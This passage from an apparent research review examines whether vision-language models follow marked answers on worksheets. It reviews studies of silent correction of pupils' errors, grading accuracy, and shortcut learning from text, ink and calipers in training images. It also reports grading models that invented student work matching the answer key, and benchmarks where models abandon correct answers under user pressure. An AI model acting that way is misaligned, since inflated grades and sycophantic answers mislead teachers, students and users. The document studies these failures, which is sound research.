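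Asking a model to disclose the cues it sees makes it more likely to mention them, but doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL to describe the visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon questions, the number of wrong answers it gave without mentioning the cue fell from 6 to 0, but it still chose the wrong answer endorsed by the cue 39 times. On 65 photographs, the same instruction made it choose the endorsed wrong answer more often, up from 83% to 95%.

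## How models handle real student work

Experimenters placed the marks in the tests described so far, but on a completed worksheet the marks show a pupil's answers, which may be wrong. Someone who uploads the page can ask a model to copy the pupil's answer, judge it, or solve the question afresh. Mark-following matters most when the model has to solve the question, but researchers have mostly studied copying and judging.

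### Whether models can see the marks

A model must detect a mark before it can follow it. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (Turski, Chiliński and Borchmann, 2025) tested models on 579 questions about ticked boxes in 88 public documents, such as tax and job forms. People scored 97.5 out of 100. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 83.2, GPT-4o scored 66.7 and GPT-4o mini scored 40.4. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which followed the marks on most of Rahimiakbar and colleagues' polygon questions, scored 71.9. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

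Some of the mistakes could distort a test of whether models follow marks. On a form with a tick beside "Master's", GPT-4o answered "Bachelor's", apparently because it matched the tick to the label on the wrong side. If this happened on a worksheet, a model that follows marks could choose B when C was ticked, and experimenters would wrongly conclude that it had ignored the mark.

Turski and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models did well because their pretraining data included many forms with labelled checkboxes, but they had no way to check this.

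Handwriting is harder to read than a tick. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 systems on 77,572 images of handwriting, many from more than 6,000 real mathematics answer sheets. Accuracy dropped sharply on complex multi-line formulas. The scores probably understate how well models read ordinary handwriting, because the paper excluded public samples that were easy for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

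Newer models read short equations well. In *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol copied 94.1% of true handwritten equations exactly, and Claude Opus 5.5 copied 94.3%. When one digit made the equation false, the figures fell to 86.1% and 83.4%.

### Three errors that look alike

Suppose a pupil has written 37 × 9 = 533, an example from *DiploMat*, and a model marks it correct. The right answer is 333. The model could have gone wrong in three ways:

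| Error | Model's copy of the pupil's answer | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the pupil | 533 | The model also accepts a typed copy of the equation |
| Silently correcting the pupil | 333 | The model reads the 5 correctly when asked for that digit alone |
| Failing to read the writing | Any number, sometimes 333 by chance | The model misreads the digit even on its own |

Trusting a pupil's wrong answer resembles assuming that a marked answer is correct. Silently correcting the answer is nearly the opposite error, because the model's own knowledge overrides what is on the page. If a study records only the final verdict, readers can't tell which error the model made.

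### Silent correction

A model that often confuses 5 with 3 will sometimes turn a wrong 533 into a correct 333 by accident, so counting corrected mistakes isn't enough to show that a model uses arithmetic to read. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama therefore measured how often each model confused one digit with another in equations where a handwritten triangle replaced the plus, minus or times sign, so that the arithmetic had no meaning. From these rates they calculated how many accidental corrections to expect.

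Ten open models then copied 300 false equations three times each. They made 431 corrections, compared with about 42 expected from their confusions. Nine of the ten made at least twice as many corrections as expected, even at the low end of the margin of error. GPT-6 Luna made 31 corrections where 4.0 were expected, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 where 1.6 were expected. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 where 2.9 were expected, which was too few to be conclusive.

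The effect is real but small on clean images. The ten open models corrected between 0.9% and 8.0% of the false equations they read. For GPT-6.1 Sol, corrections explain about one point of the eight-point difference between true and false equations. Much of the rest may come from the model using arithmetic to work out unclear digits when the equation is true.

Poor eyesight isn't the whole explanation. All ten open models changed some digits when copying a whole equation that they read correctly when asked for the digit alone. They could also copy false equations, because they corrected at most 0.7% of typed ones. On photographs of handwritten solutions, they replaced a wrong value with the right one in 7% to 32% of readings. They wrote a different value, equally far from the one on the page, only three times. (The method for predicting accidental corrections did not work properly on the photographs,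 so the exact excess is unknown.)

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect of the same kind outside mathematics. They altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird, and asked five models neutral questions such as how many legs the animal had. Average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of all answers, or about nine in ten of the mistakes, would have been correct for the unaltered image.

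The models scored 100% on the unaltered images, but that doesn't show they can count, since they could have answered from memory. The share of mistakes that match the expected answer is better evidence of whether they count or rely on memory. Accuracy rose by 21 points when the researchers removed the background, which suggests that the background had prompted the expected answer.

One of their tests didn't depend on knowledge of the world. They drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. For that cell, the models often gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. Similarly, if nine answers on a worksheet are right and the tenth is wrong, the nine could lead a model to expect the tenth to be right too.

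A model that is strongly biased towards the correct answer may report it in place of a pupil's mistake, much as a model may miss the fourth stripe. The 2025 figures are a poor guide to how often this happens on worksheets, because counting the legs on a strange bird is a different task from reading a digit, and the models tested are now old.

Silent correction also occurs in grading software that transcribes a page before grading it. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a student who wrote 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1-mini corrected the mistake in one of three transcriptions. Instructing the model not to correct errors prevented this in the example, though not in every case. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) also instructs the model to preserve mistakes when transcribing, but gives it the original problem to help it read messy handwriting. Seeing the problem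 could help the model read more accurately but also make it more likely to correct mistakes.

Models can also take the expected answer from an answer key. According to *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), models sometimes invented student work that resembled the reference solution, which inflated the scores. In one case, a model failed to read a rotated page and silently substituted a correct answer it had invented.

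### How well models judge students' answers

For *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (2025), Nath, Bathina and colleagues altered worked solutions to 609 school problems and had 43 people copy them out by hand. Of the resulting 2,244 pages, 85% contained an error, and the other 15% had only harmless changes, such as a renamed variable.

Nine models then judged whether each page contained an error. The study reports two scores for each model: ordinary accuracy, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on pages with and without errors. Together with the 85% figure, these scores determine how often a model made each kind of mistake. The results for five of the models are roughly:

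| Model | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53% | 27% |
| Pixtral-124B | 80% | 16% |

Most of these models, all from 2024, accepted at least half of the wrong solutions, but GPT-4o-mini found fault with almost everything. Some of the planted errors were minor, such as inconsistent terminology, so accepting a "wrong" solution didn't always mean accepting a wrong answer.

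When asked to correct the solutions instead, Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 76% of the pages, although it had judged only 54% of them correctly. It must have known how to solve many of the problems whose errors it missed. A model may work through the problem afresh when asked for a corrected solution, but only skim the pupil's reasoning when asked for a verdict. Asking for a correction also implies that the solution contains an error, which was true of most pages.

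The collection includes 430 multiple-choice pages, which could have shown whether models treat a pupil's chosen option as correct. But the models were instructed to ignore the option and judge only the written explanation.

*The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on *DrawEduMath* (2025), a collection of 2,030 pages of American pupils' handwritten and hand-drawn mathematics. Teachers had described the pages and answered questions about them. Every model was worse at describing pages with mistakes than pages without. Among answers to the same problem, the gap was 6 points for GPT-5 and up to 10 for Llama 4 Scout.

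The gap remained in all four models tested on 336 pages that one of the researchers had redrawn neatly, so messiness doesn't explain it. The models often seemed to describe what a correct page would show. In one example, a pupil had drawn 12 squares to represent cups of paint, but the model's output gave 9, the number a correct answer needed. The researchers could compare some of the wrong descriptions of faulty work with correct pages, and 29% to 35% of these descriptions matched what most of the correct pages showed.

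Some of those matches have another cause. For example, one question was how many dots a pupil had put in an array, but the pupil hadn't drawn an array. A model that answers as if the array exists will probably give the usual number, whether or not it tends to treat pupils' work as correct.

The models also had no general tendency to approve the work when asked directly about mistakes. Some reported errors that weren't there and others overlooked real ones, with no consistent pattern even among models from the same developer.

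In *Seeing the Big Picture*, Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2025) come closest to separating how well models read an answer from how well they judge it. They gave models worksheets with 288 arithmetic answers from pupils in Ghana and asked the models to copy each final answer and say whether it was correct.

| Model | Answers read correctly | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 95% |
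| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 | 76% | 84% |

Two of the models judged more answers correctly than they read correctly. Henkel and colleagues suggest that the models used the mathematics to make up for poor reading. Another, simpler explanation is that a model can misread a wrong answer and still correctly mark it wrong, for example by reading an incorrect 201 as 207.

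The paper reports that the Claude models erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted a wrong answer in 20.8% of all cases and rejected a right one in 1.7%. The direction of these errors is in doubt, however, because the numbers fit the paper's account only if 51% of the pupils' answers were right, and the paper says 51% were wrong. If 51% were wrong, the model erred mostly by rejecting right answers. In the mistake the paper illustrates, GPT-4.1 also rejected a right answer, a 15, because the working above it was faulty.

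The largest recent study, Schaus and Ronval's *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), had more encouraging results. Two models graded 1,752 handwritten papers from a Belgian engineering entrance exam held in June 2026. The models received a list of the steps that earned marks, so they were partly comparing the work with a supplied solution. Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks correlated with the examiners' at 0.92 to 0.97, and Gemini and the examiners agreed on who had passed in 85% to 92% of cases. On average, Gemini was slightly stricter than the examiners in three of the four subjects and slightly more lenient in calculus.

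The smaller GLM 5.3 Flash over-marked calculus papers by an average of 9.7% of the available marks. Schaus and Ronval found that it tended to credit steps that looked like the right formula but contained subtle errors, so it may have relied more on how the working looked than on the pupil's answer. An average can also hide errors in both directions, and some examiners had accidentally given full marks for blank answers.

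### Do models expect written answers to be right?

Models seem to expect correct work, to some degree, when they read or describe a page. The evidence is clearest in *DiploMat*, which accounted for ordinary misreading, and the *DrawEduMath* results also suggest it. But this expectation doesn't necessarily mean that models have learned that most written answers are right.

Suppose half of all pupils correctly answer 333 to 37 × 9, and the rest are spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, including 533. Each wrong answer then has a 2.5% share, so 333 is 20 times as common as 533. To transcribe answers as accurately as possible, a reader unsure whether the first digit is a 3 or a 5 should choose 5 only if the pen strokes are more than 20 times as likely to come from a 5 as from a 3. If only 20% of pupils were right, 333 would still be five times as common as 533. Silent correction can therefore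 be sensible even when most pupils are wrong, because the right answer is the most common single answer.

A model that generally expects written answers to be right could also make opposite errors on different questions. If it is sure that 37 × 9 is 333, it is more likely to read a pupil's 533 as 333. If it can read the writing but can't solve the problem, it is more likely to accept the pupil's answer. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that models that were better at solving physics problems also graded imperfect solutions more accurately. This fits the explanation, but better solvers would also be better at finding mistakes without any such expectation.

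All the models in that study graded perfect solutions more accurately than imperfect ones. This is weak evidence of trust, because a grader that gave everyone full marks would grade every perfect solution correctly.

In the other studies, models showed no general habit of accepting what pupils wrote. GPT-4o-mini rejected most correct solutions, the models tested on *DrawEduMath* erred in both directions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was usually a little stricter than the examiners. A request to grade also implies that the answer may be wrong, so models could be more inclined to trust written answers when asked to solve the question instead.

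Even if a model clearly expects answers to be correct, it may not have learned this from marked pages. Lucy and colleagues point out that developers train models mostly on correct mathematics, much of it ordinary text. A model trained only on typed arithmetic would see 37 × 9 = 333 far more often than 37 × 9 = 533. To show that marked pages contribute to the expectation, researchers would again have to compare how the model handles the page and a typed version of it.

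### Material for better tests

The university exam scripts in *Multimodal examination answer data*, mentioned earlier, could help show where a grading model goes wrong. The scripts answer 12 questions, each with a model answer and three to five marking criteria. Examiners gave a separate mark for each of the 47 criteria, so a researcher could see which weak part of an answer a model had credited. Nobody has published model results with the collection, and access is restricted because some pages show students' names.

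The dataset's records contain no transcriptions, so a researcher can't tell whether a model accepted a mistake or corrected it while reading. It is also unclear from the description whether the scans show the examiners' ticks and marks, which could reveal the grade. With only 12 questions, a quirk in one could noticeably affect the results.

*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) is another source of realistic wrong answers. It contains 44 questions from Japan's national school tests, 20 of them multiple-choice, and reports the share of about 900,000 pupils who gave each type of answer. Experimenters could use it to write either a common or a rare wrong answer on the same page. If models accepted the common one more often, they might be reproducing pupils' misconceptions, a possibility that the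 earlier worked example left out.

None of the studies of student work described here compares a model's own solution with and without the pupil's answer on the page. The erasure test suggested earlier for circles would work for this, as long as the model also had to copy out the pupil's answer. Suppose the model solved the problem correctly with the pupil's wrong answer erased, but gave that wrong answer when it was visible. If the model could also copy the answer accurately, neither silent correction nor poor reading would explain the change.

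## Training data in which a mark or text gives away the label

Nobody seems to have trained models on worksheets with and without the marks, but researchers have studied other images in which something visible gives away the answer, sometimes by changing the training data. These include web images whose captions repeat the words printed in them, and medical images that a doctor or technician marked, often because they already suspected what was wrong.

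### Captions that repeat the words in a picture

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. The software found text in 54.6% of them. A third of all images contained at least one word that also appeared in the caption, for example when a shop lists a mug under the slogan printed on it. About 15% of all caption words exactly matched a word in the image, and about 30% did when the researchers allowed for misspellings.

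The audit is probably least reliable for worksheets, because the software did badly on images with more than 100 separate words, and a full exam page can easily have that many. Such images made up about 2% of the collection.

LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption, and dropped the pairs with low scores. Lin and colleagues found that painting out the printed text lowered the average CLIP score from 0.336 to 0.297, while painting out randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.326. So the filter favoured images with their captions printed on them, and would also tend to keep a scanned answer key if the caption repeated the answers.

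The way CLIP trains explains why such captions are a problem. The model receives a batch of images and captions and has to work out which belong together. Its loss for image *i* is

−ln( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity the model gives to image *i* and caption *j*, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. With 8,192 pairs in a batch, as in the larger training runs described below, a model that guesses has a loss of ln 8,192, or 9.01 nats. If the caption of a book cover is the book's title, a model that can read can bring this close to zero without recognising any objects. On a four-option question, a circled answer can save a guessing model at most 1.386 nats.

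### Training with and without the text

Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of LAION images, keeping the number of images and the settings the same. They tested the models on 38 tasks, including ImageNet, in which a model matches photographs to 1,000 category names. The table gives results for one of their two network designs, trained on 12 million images.

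| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Average score on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 31.4% | 0.351 |
| No text in the image | 37.0% | 0.364 |
| Text in every image | 12.9% | 0.225 |
| Text in every image, no caption words among it | 30.2% | 0.320 |
| Text in every image, at least 30% of caption words among it | 5.9% | 0.165 |
| Text in every image, all caption words among it | 2.1% | 0.114 |

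The model trained only on images with text learned to read, but it learned less about what things look like. Its accuracy on ImageNet was less than half that of the random-sample model, but it was better than the first two models at matching a picture of a printed word to that word.

The last three rows matter most for marked pages. All three models saw text in every training image, but the model whose captions didn't repeat the text did almost as well as the one trained on a random sample. The model whose captions contained only printed words learned hardly anything about objects. This suggests that most of the harm came from the link between text and caption rather than from the text itself. It also supports the earlier argument that circles on worksheets matter only if they predict the answer text.

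The comparison is imperfect because Lin and colleagues selected different images for each row instead of rewriting the captions of the same images. An image whose whole caption is printed on it is often a poster or a book cover, with few objects to learn from, and its caption tends to be short. Unmatched text also hurt performance, since the model trained with it was still seven points behind the one trained without text. Some of that gap may come from the matching method, which counted only exact matches. If the software misread a printed word, an image whose caption repeated that word could still end up in the "no caption words" group.

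Results from a second collection, Conceptual 12M, support the same reading. It wasn't filtered with CLIP, and only 6% of its caption words exactly match text printed in the images. With 3 million Conceptual 12M images, training only on images with text lowered ImageNet accuracy from 14.2% to 11.3%. With 3 million LAION images, it fell from 13.1% to 5.2%. Accuracy therefore fell less where captions were less closely linked to printed text, although the two collections differ in other ways too.

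Interleaved data, in which images keep their places among the text, may be safer still. In MMC4, one such collection, half of the 527 million images contain text, but that text makes up only about 3% of the words in the accompanying passages, which are much longer than captions. But Lin and colleagues didn't train any models on MMC4, and even with a low average, a few passages could have the answer to a question in both the image and the text.

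### What removing the text costs

Removing images that contain text from the training data also takes away a model's chance to learn to read. Lin and colleagues measured this effect with BLIP, which is closer than CLIP to current vision-language models because it can write captions and answer questions. They pretrained it on sets of 3 million images, then fine-tuned it for each task. The questions in VQAv2 are about ordinary photographs, while those in TextVQA require reading. The TextCaps task is to find the image that matches a caption mentioning printed text.

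| Pretraining images | VQAv2 | TextVQA | TextCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 71.1% | 15.4% | 56.3% |
| No text in the image | 71.2% | 13.7% | 31.8% |
| Text in every image | 68.9% | 19.1% | 70.1% |
| Text in every image, no caption words among it | 71.1% | 14.0% | 38.1% |

Training without text barely improved performance on ordinary photographs and made it much worse on tasks that require reading. The last row is more surprising, because BLIP barely learned to read unless the captions repeated some of the words in the images, even though every training image contained text.

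Worksheets probably involve the same trade-off. If developers painted out every circle and tick, a model could not learn that marked answers tend to be right, but it would also have fewer examples for learning to read marks, a skill it needs to identify which box a patient ticked on a form.

Lin and colleagues also built a larger filtered collection of 107 million images from the two billion in LAION. They removed every image in which the software had found text, kept only attractive images with high CLIP scores, and removed near-duplicates. A CLIP model trained on this collection gave pictures of printed words an average similarity of 0.163 to those words, about half of the 0.317 that OpenAI's CLIP gave. The model still matched pictures of words to the words themselves to some extent because the software had missed some text.

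The filtered model scored 52.6% on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on almost four times as many images, scored 63.3%, and a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered images scored 45.9%. A model can evidently do reasonably well without training on images of text, but the other filters may explain much of the filtered model's lead over the unfiltered one.

### Ink and rulers on skin

When doctors circle a mole in ink, they often suspect cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) is the best-known test of whether such ink misleads a neural network. Researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They gave both sets of photographs to a network approved for medical use in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 skin images.

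The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles as melanomas in photographs without ink, and 58 in photographs with ink. It found 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. When the researchers cropped the marked photographs to show only the mole, false alarms fell to three, fewer than for the unmarked photographs. Cropping removed the surrounding skin as well as the ink, so removing the ink can't account for the whole improvement.

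The network still used the mole itself when ink was present. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, which means the network still ranked most marked melanomas above most marked benign moles. The ink mainly raised the scores, which pushed many benign moles over the threshold. A circled answer has a similar effect in the earlier worked example, where the model adds the mark to its own evidence.

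The researchers suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common on melanomas in its training images. That is plausible, but they varied only the test images, so their experiment doesn't show whether the training images caused the association. Lim and Lee's experiment with pre-marked options has the same limitation.

Rulers can have an even stronger effect. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six types of scale bar to pictures of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without a scale bar, the approved network they tested correctly classified 87.9% of the benign moles. With four of the six types, this figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%. The other two types had no significant effect on it. A test with only one of those two would have missed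 the effect, so it makes sense to try several styles of answer mark on worksheets.

For *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), other researchers changed the training set to reproduce the bias towards false alarms. They removed images of benign lesions with ink from a public collection and duplicated images of malignant lesions with ink. The more duplicates they added, the more strongly ink predicted cancer. They did the same with rulers.

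*Global Saliency* (2019) used 12,563 photographs, some with ink showing where a doctor had taken a biopsy. In the original training set, ink appeared on 48% of ordinary moles, 58% of melanomas and 76% of actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage. In another version, 66% of the images for every diagnosis had ink, which removed the link between ink and diagnosis. The researchers then compared how much networks trained on the different versions relied on the inked pixels. Moving the circles on worksheets to random options would similarly keep the marks but remove their link with the correct answer.

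Ink on the skin gives away a diagnosis only if it is more common with some diagnoses than with others. Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021) left ink in the images they used for *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*. Every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal, and the network only had to judge whether it had spread beyond the top layer of skin. They thought doctors were about equally likely to mark either kind, though they acknowledged that thicker melanomas might have more ink on them.

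### Calipers on ultrasound scans

Ultrasound research comes closest to training a model on images with the marks removed. Operators put small markers called calipers on a scan to measure an organ, and add text labels. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, found that the calipers and text in national databases correlate with the standard view a network has to identify.

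In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 3,775 scans from late pregnancy to outline organs. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (identical). When they erased the caliper marks and text from the test scans, the average score fell by 2 to 6 points, depending on the part of the body.

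Erasing marks can leave smudges, which might also confuse a network. A second test avoided this problem by using 110 recordings of real examinations in which the operator had frozen the picture before adding the marks, so the scan underneath stayed the same. The next table shows how closely each network's outline before the marks were added matched its outline afterward. The second network was trained on images with the marks painted out.

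| Part of the body | Trained with marks | Trained with marks painted out |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 89.1 | 98.4 |
| Abdomen | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| Femur | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Cervix | 82.4 | 97.0 |

These scores measure consistency, not accuracy, but they show that removing marks from the training images made a network less sensitive to marks later. The researchers didn't try moving the calipers to random places, so their result can't show how much of the sensitivity came from the link between marks and organs and how much came from just having marks in the training images.

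Training labels are sometimes taken from marks on the images. For *Whole-examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* (2024), researchers used software to extract the operators' calipers from about 40,000 images and used them as training labels. If the calipers stay visible in the training images, a network can get every label right by finding them. A model can do the same with exercises whose recorded answers come from pupils' circles, if the circles stay visible.

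### Hospital tokens on chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best template for an experiment on worksheets. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to show left or right, and the tokens often differ between hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two, so a network that recognised the hospital could predict the disease fairly well without using any information from the lungs.

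To test whether networks would do this, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana. The last two columns give the AUC, the chance that a patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without.

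| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did at the two hospitals they were trained on, but not at Indiana. In the group where disease rates differed most between the two hospitals, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, so the network must have combined the hospital with signs of disease to reach 0.899.

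Only 39 patients in Indiana had pneumonia, so the results there are less precise, and the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 is well within the margins of error. The improvement at the familiar hospitals, from 0.739 to 0.899, is much too large to be due to chance.

The tokens may have mattered little. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, and for NIH images it could do this from most regions alone, so painting out the tokens would probably not have solved the problem. Worksheets could also contain clues besides the circles, such as the layout of a particular publisher's answer keys.

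### Marks in newer medical data

Recent medical data still contain these marks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined about 7,700 multiple-choice medical questions with images, drawn from six datasets. They used GPT-5.4 to look for questions in which an arrow, circle or other added mark hints at the answer, and found 856 strong candidates. They edited the marks out of 200 images, which gives researchers matched pairs for testing current vision-language models. Experts reviewed 46 of the edits and judged 45 medically valid.

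They treat a mark as a shortcut only if it lets a model bypass the reasoning that the question is meant to test. An arrow isn't necessarily a shortcut, because it can be part of the question, as in "What is the structure at the arrow?"

Current models do use other hints in these questions. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When Wang and colleagues edited the options to remove this difference, average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, and models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often. They tested open models and changed only the questions, so this result again doesn't show where the models learned to use such hints.

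Medical training datasets differ in how they handle marks. *Significant reduction in manual annotation costs in ultrasound medical image database construction* used 8,500 thyroid scans selected to have no arrows or measurement marks. *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) instead adds scribbles, rectangles and ellipses to training images, since doctors often annotate images and a model should understand those annotations. The shape is random, so it can't reveal the answer, but its position indicates the relevant part of the image.

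*OpenMedReason* (2026) includes questions about the meaning of arrows, circles and boxes. The instructions for writing its other questions forbid any mention of such marks. This rule doesn't remove the marks from the images, so a model could still learn from them.

### How far the comparison with worksheets goes

Medical ink and the marks on an answer key both record the judgment of someone who knew more about the case than the model. Both are often missing when someone uses the model, because a new patient's mole has no ink yet and a new worksheet is blank. Pupils' circles fit the comparison less well, since many pupils are guessing.

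A model has to learn a harder rule from marked worksheets than the melanoma network did from ink. The network made one decision, and ink always indicated the same result, so it only had to associate a patch of violet with a higher score. On worksheets, the circled option may be A on one page and C on the next, so the model has to find the circle, work out which option it marks, and give that option as its answer. Current models can already do each of these steps separately.

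In this respect, printed captions are a better comparison. The model has to learn to copy whatever words are printed in the image, including combinations that weren't in its training data, because the mere presence of text doesn't indicate any one caption. This is much like giving whichever answer is circled. But the models in those experiments were mostly trained to match images with captions, and they started from scratch, without a language model's knowledge of school subjects.

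The share of images that contain the cue also differs greatly. Printed text appears in more than half of the images in LAION-2B, and ink appeared in at least about half of the images for every diagnosis in *Global Saliency*. Marked pages may make up less than one in a thousand images in a web corpus. CLIP's response to red circles suggests that rare marks can still affect a model, but none of the training experiments described here tested a cue that rare.

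### The missing experiment

The training experiment proposed earlier could start small, with 20,000 multiple-choice pages whose answers researchers have checked. They could make three versions of each page and train a separate copy of the same model on each version.

| Version of the training pages | How often the marked answer is right | Expected accuracy gap if models learn from the link |
|---|---|---|
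| Blank | No marks | About the same as before training |
| Marked correctly | 100% | Larger |
| Marked at random | 25% | Smaller, perhaps zero |

All three versions must have the same text for the model to predict, the same page order and the same training settings. Researchers should also measure the accuracy gap in the starting model, because that model has probably already seen marked pages.

They would then test each model on new questions with no mark, with the right answer marked, and with each wrong answer marked in turn. The main measure would be how often a model chooses a wrong answer because it is marked. With 2,000 questions and models that do this about 30% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about three percentage points. Two training runs on identical data can also differ by chance, so each version needs several runs.

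If the model trained on correct marks follows wrong marks more often than the one trained on blank pages, then training on marked pages can cause a model to follow marks. But if random marks had the same effect as correct ones, the model would have learned only to attend to circles, not that a circled answer is correct.

The model trained on correct marks may learn less about solving the questions, just as the CLIP models that learned to read learned less about objects. Lower confidence in its own answers would then partly explain why it follows marks more. To separate this effect from a learned association between marks and correct answers, researchers should compare the models' accuracy without marks and also analyze only the questions that all of them can solve without marks.

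If the marks are always right, it is also impossible to tell sensible trust from excessive trust, because always following the mark is the best strategy on the training pages. One solution, based on Zech and colleagues' five groups, is to add versions in which the marks are right 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. According to the earlier calculation, a model trained on marks that are right 75% of the time should give up its own answer only if it is less than 75% sure of it. If it often gives up answers it was 90% sure of, it trusts the marks too much.

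Two more variations would bring the experiment closer to real training. The first would mix the marked pages into a much larger collection, at shares such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%, to show how common they have to be to have an effect. The second would pair the pages with plain transcriptions that don't state the answer separately, to test whether the accompanying text matters as much as the theory predicts.

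The test questions should include marks and subjects that the training pages lacked. A model that has learned only to follow pencil circles in biology exercises may not follow a yellow highlight in a history quiz. Researchers should also give every model the same post-training and test it again to see whether it still follows the marks.

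## Whether mark-following goes with other kinds of deference

A model that picks circled answers may also give in when a user disagrees with it, or trust a written description over the picture. Even if the same models do all of these things, one habit may not have caused the others. A weak model, for example, is often unsure of its own answers, so by the earlier calculation it should rely on any answer it receives, whether from a circle, a user or a caption.

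### Giving in to users

*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces MM-SY, a benchmark of sycophancy in vision-language models. It has 1,500 simple questions about photographs, 150 for each of ten tasks such as naming colours and counting objects. After the model answers a four-option question, the user asks it to switch to a wrong option. The request may be a suggestion, a polite hint that the answer is wrong, or a flat rejection. The table shows how often five of the ten models tested switched.

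| Model | Suggestion | Polite hint | Flat rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.4% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | 95.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4V | 30.9% | 30.6% | 56.8% |
| InternLM-XComposer2-1.8B | 33.3% | 20.2% | 33.0% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B gave in almost every time, yet it was the only model in Lim and Lee's experiment whose choices the marks did not significantly change. This would be good evidence that giving in and following marks are separate behaviors if LLaVA could detect the marks, but nobody checked whether it could. The two experiments also used very different questions.

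These models are old, but newer ones still defer to wrong answers. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. The researchers kept the questions that each model got right, then asserted a wrong answer, either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered. The next table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over five ways of asserting it.

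| Model | Claim comes with the question | Claim comes after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |

Grok often accepted a wrong answer that came with the question but usually kept its own answer once it had given one. Yao and colleagues drew the same distinction for text models. A circle on a worksheet also comes with the question, so the middle column is the better comparison for mark-following.

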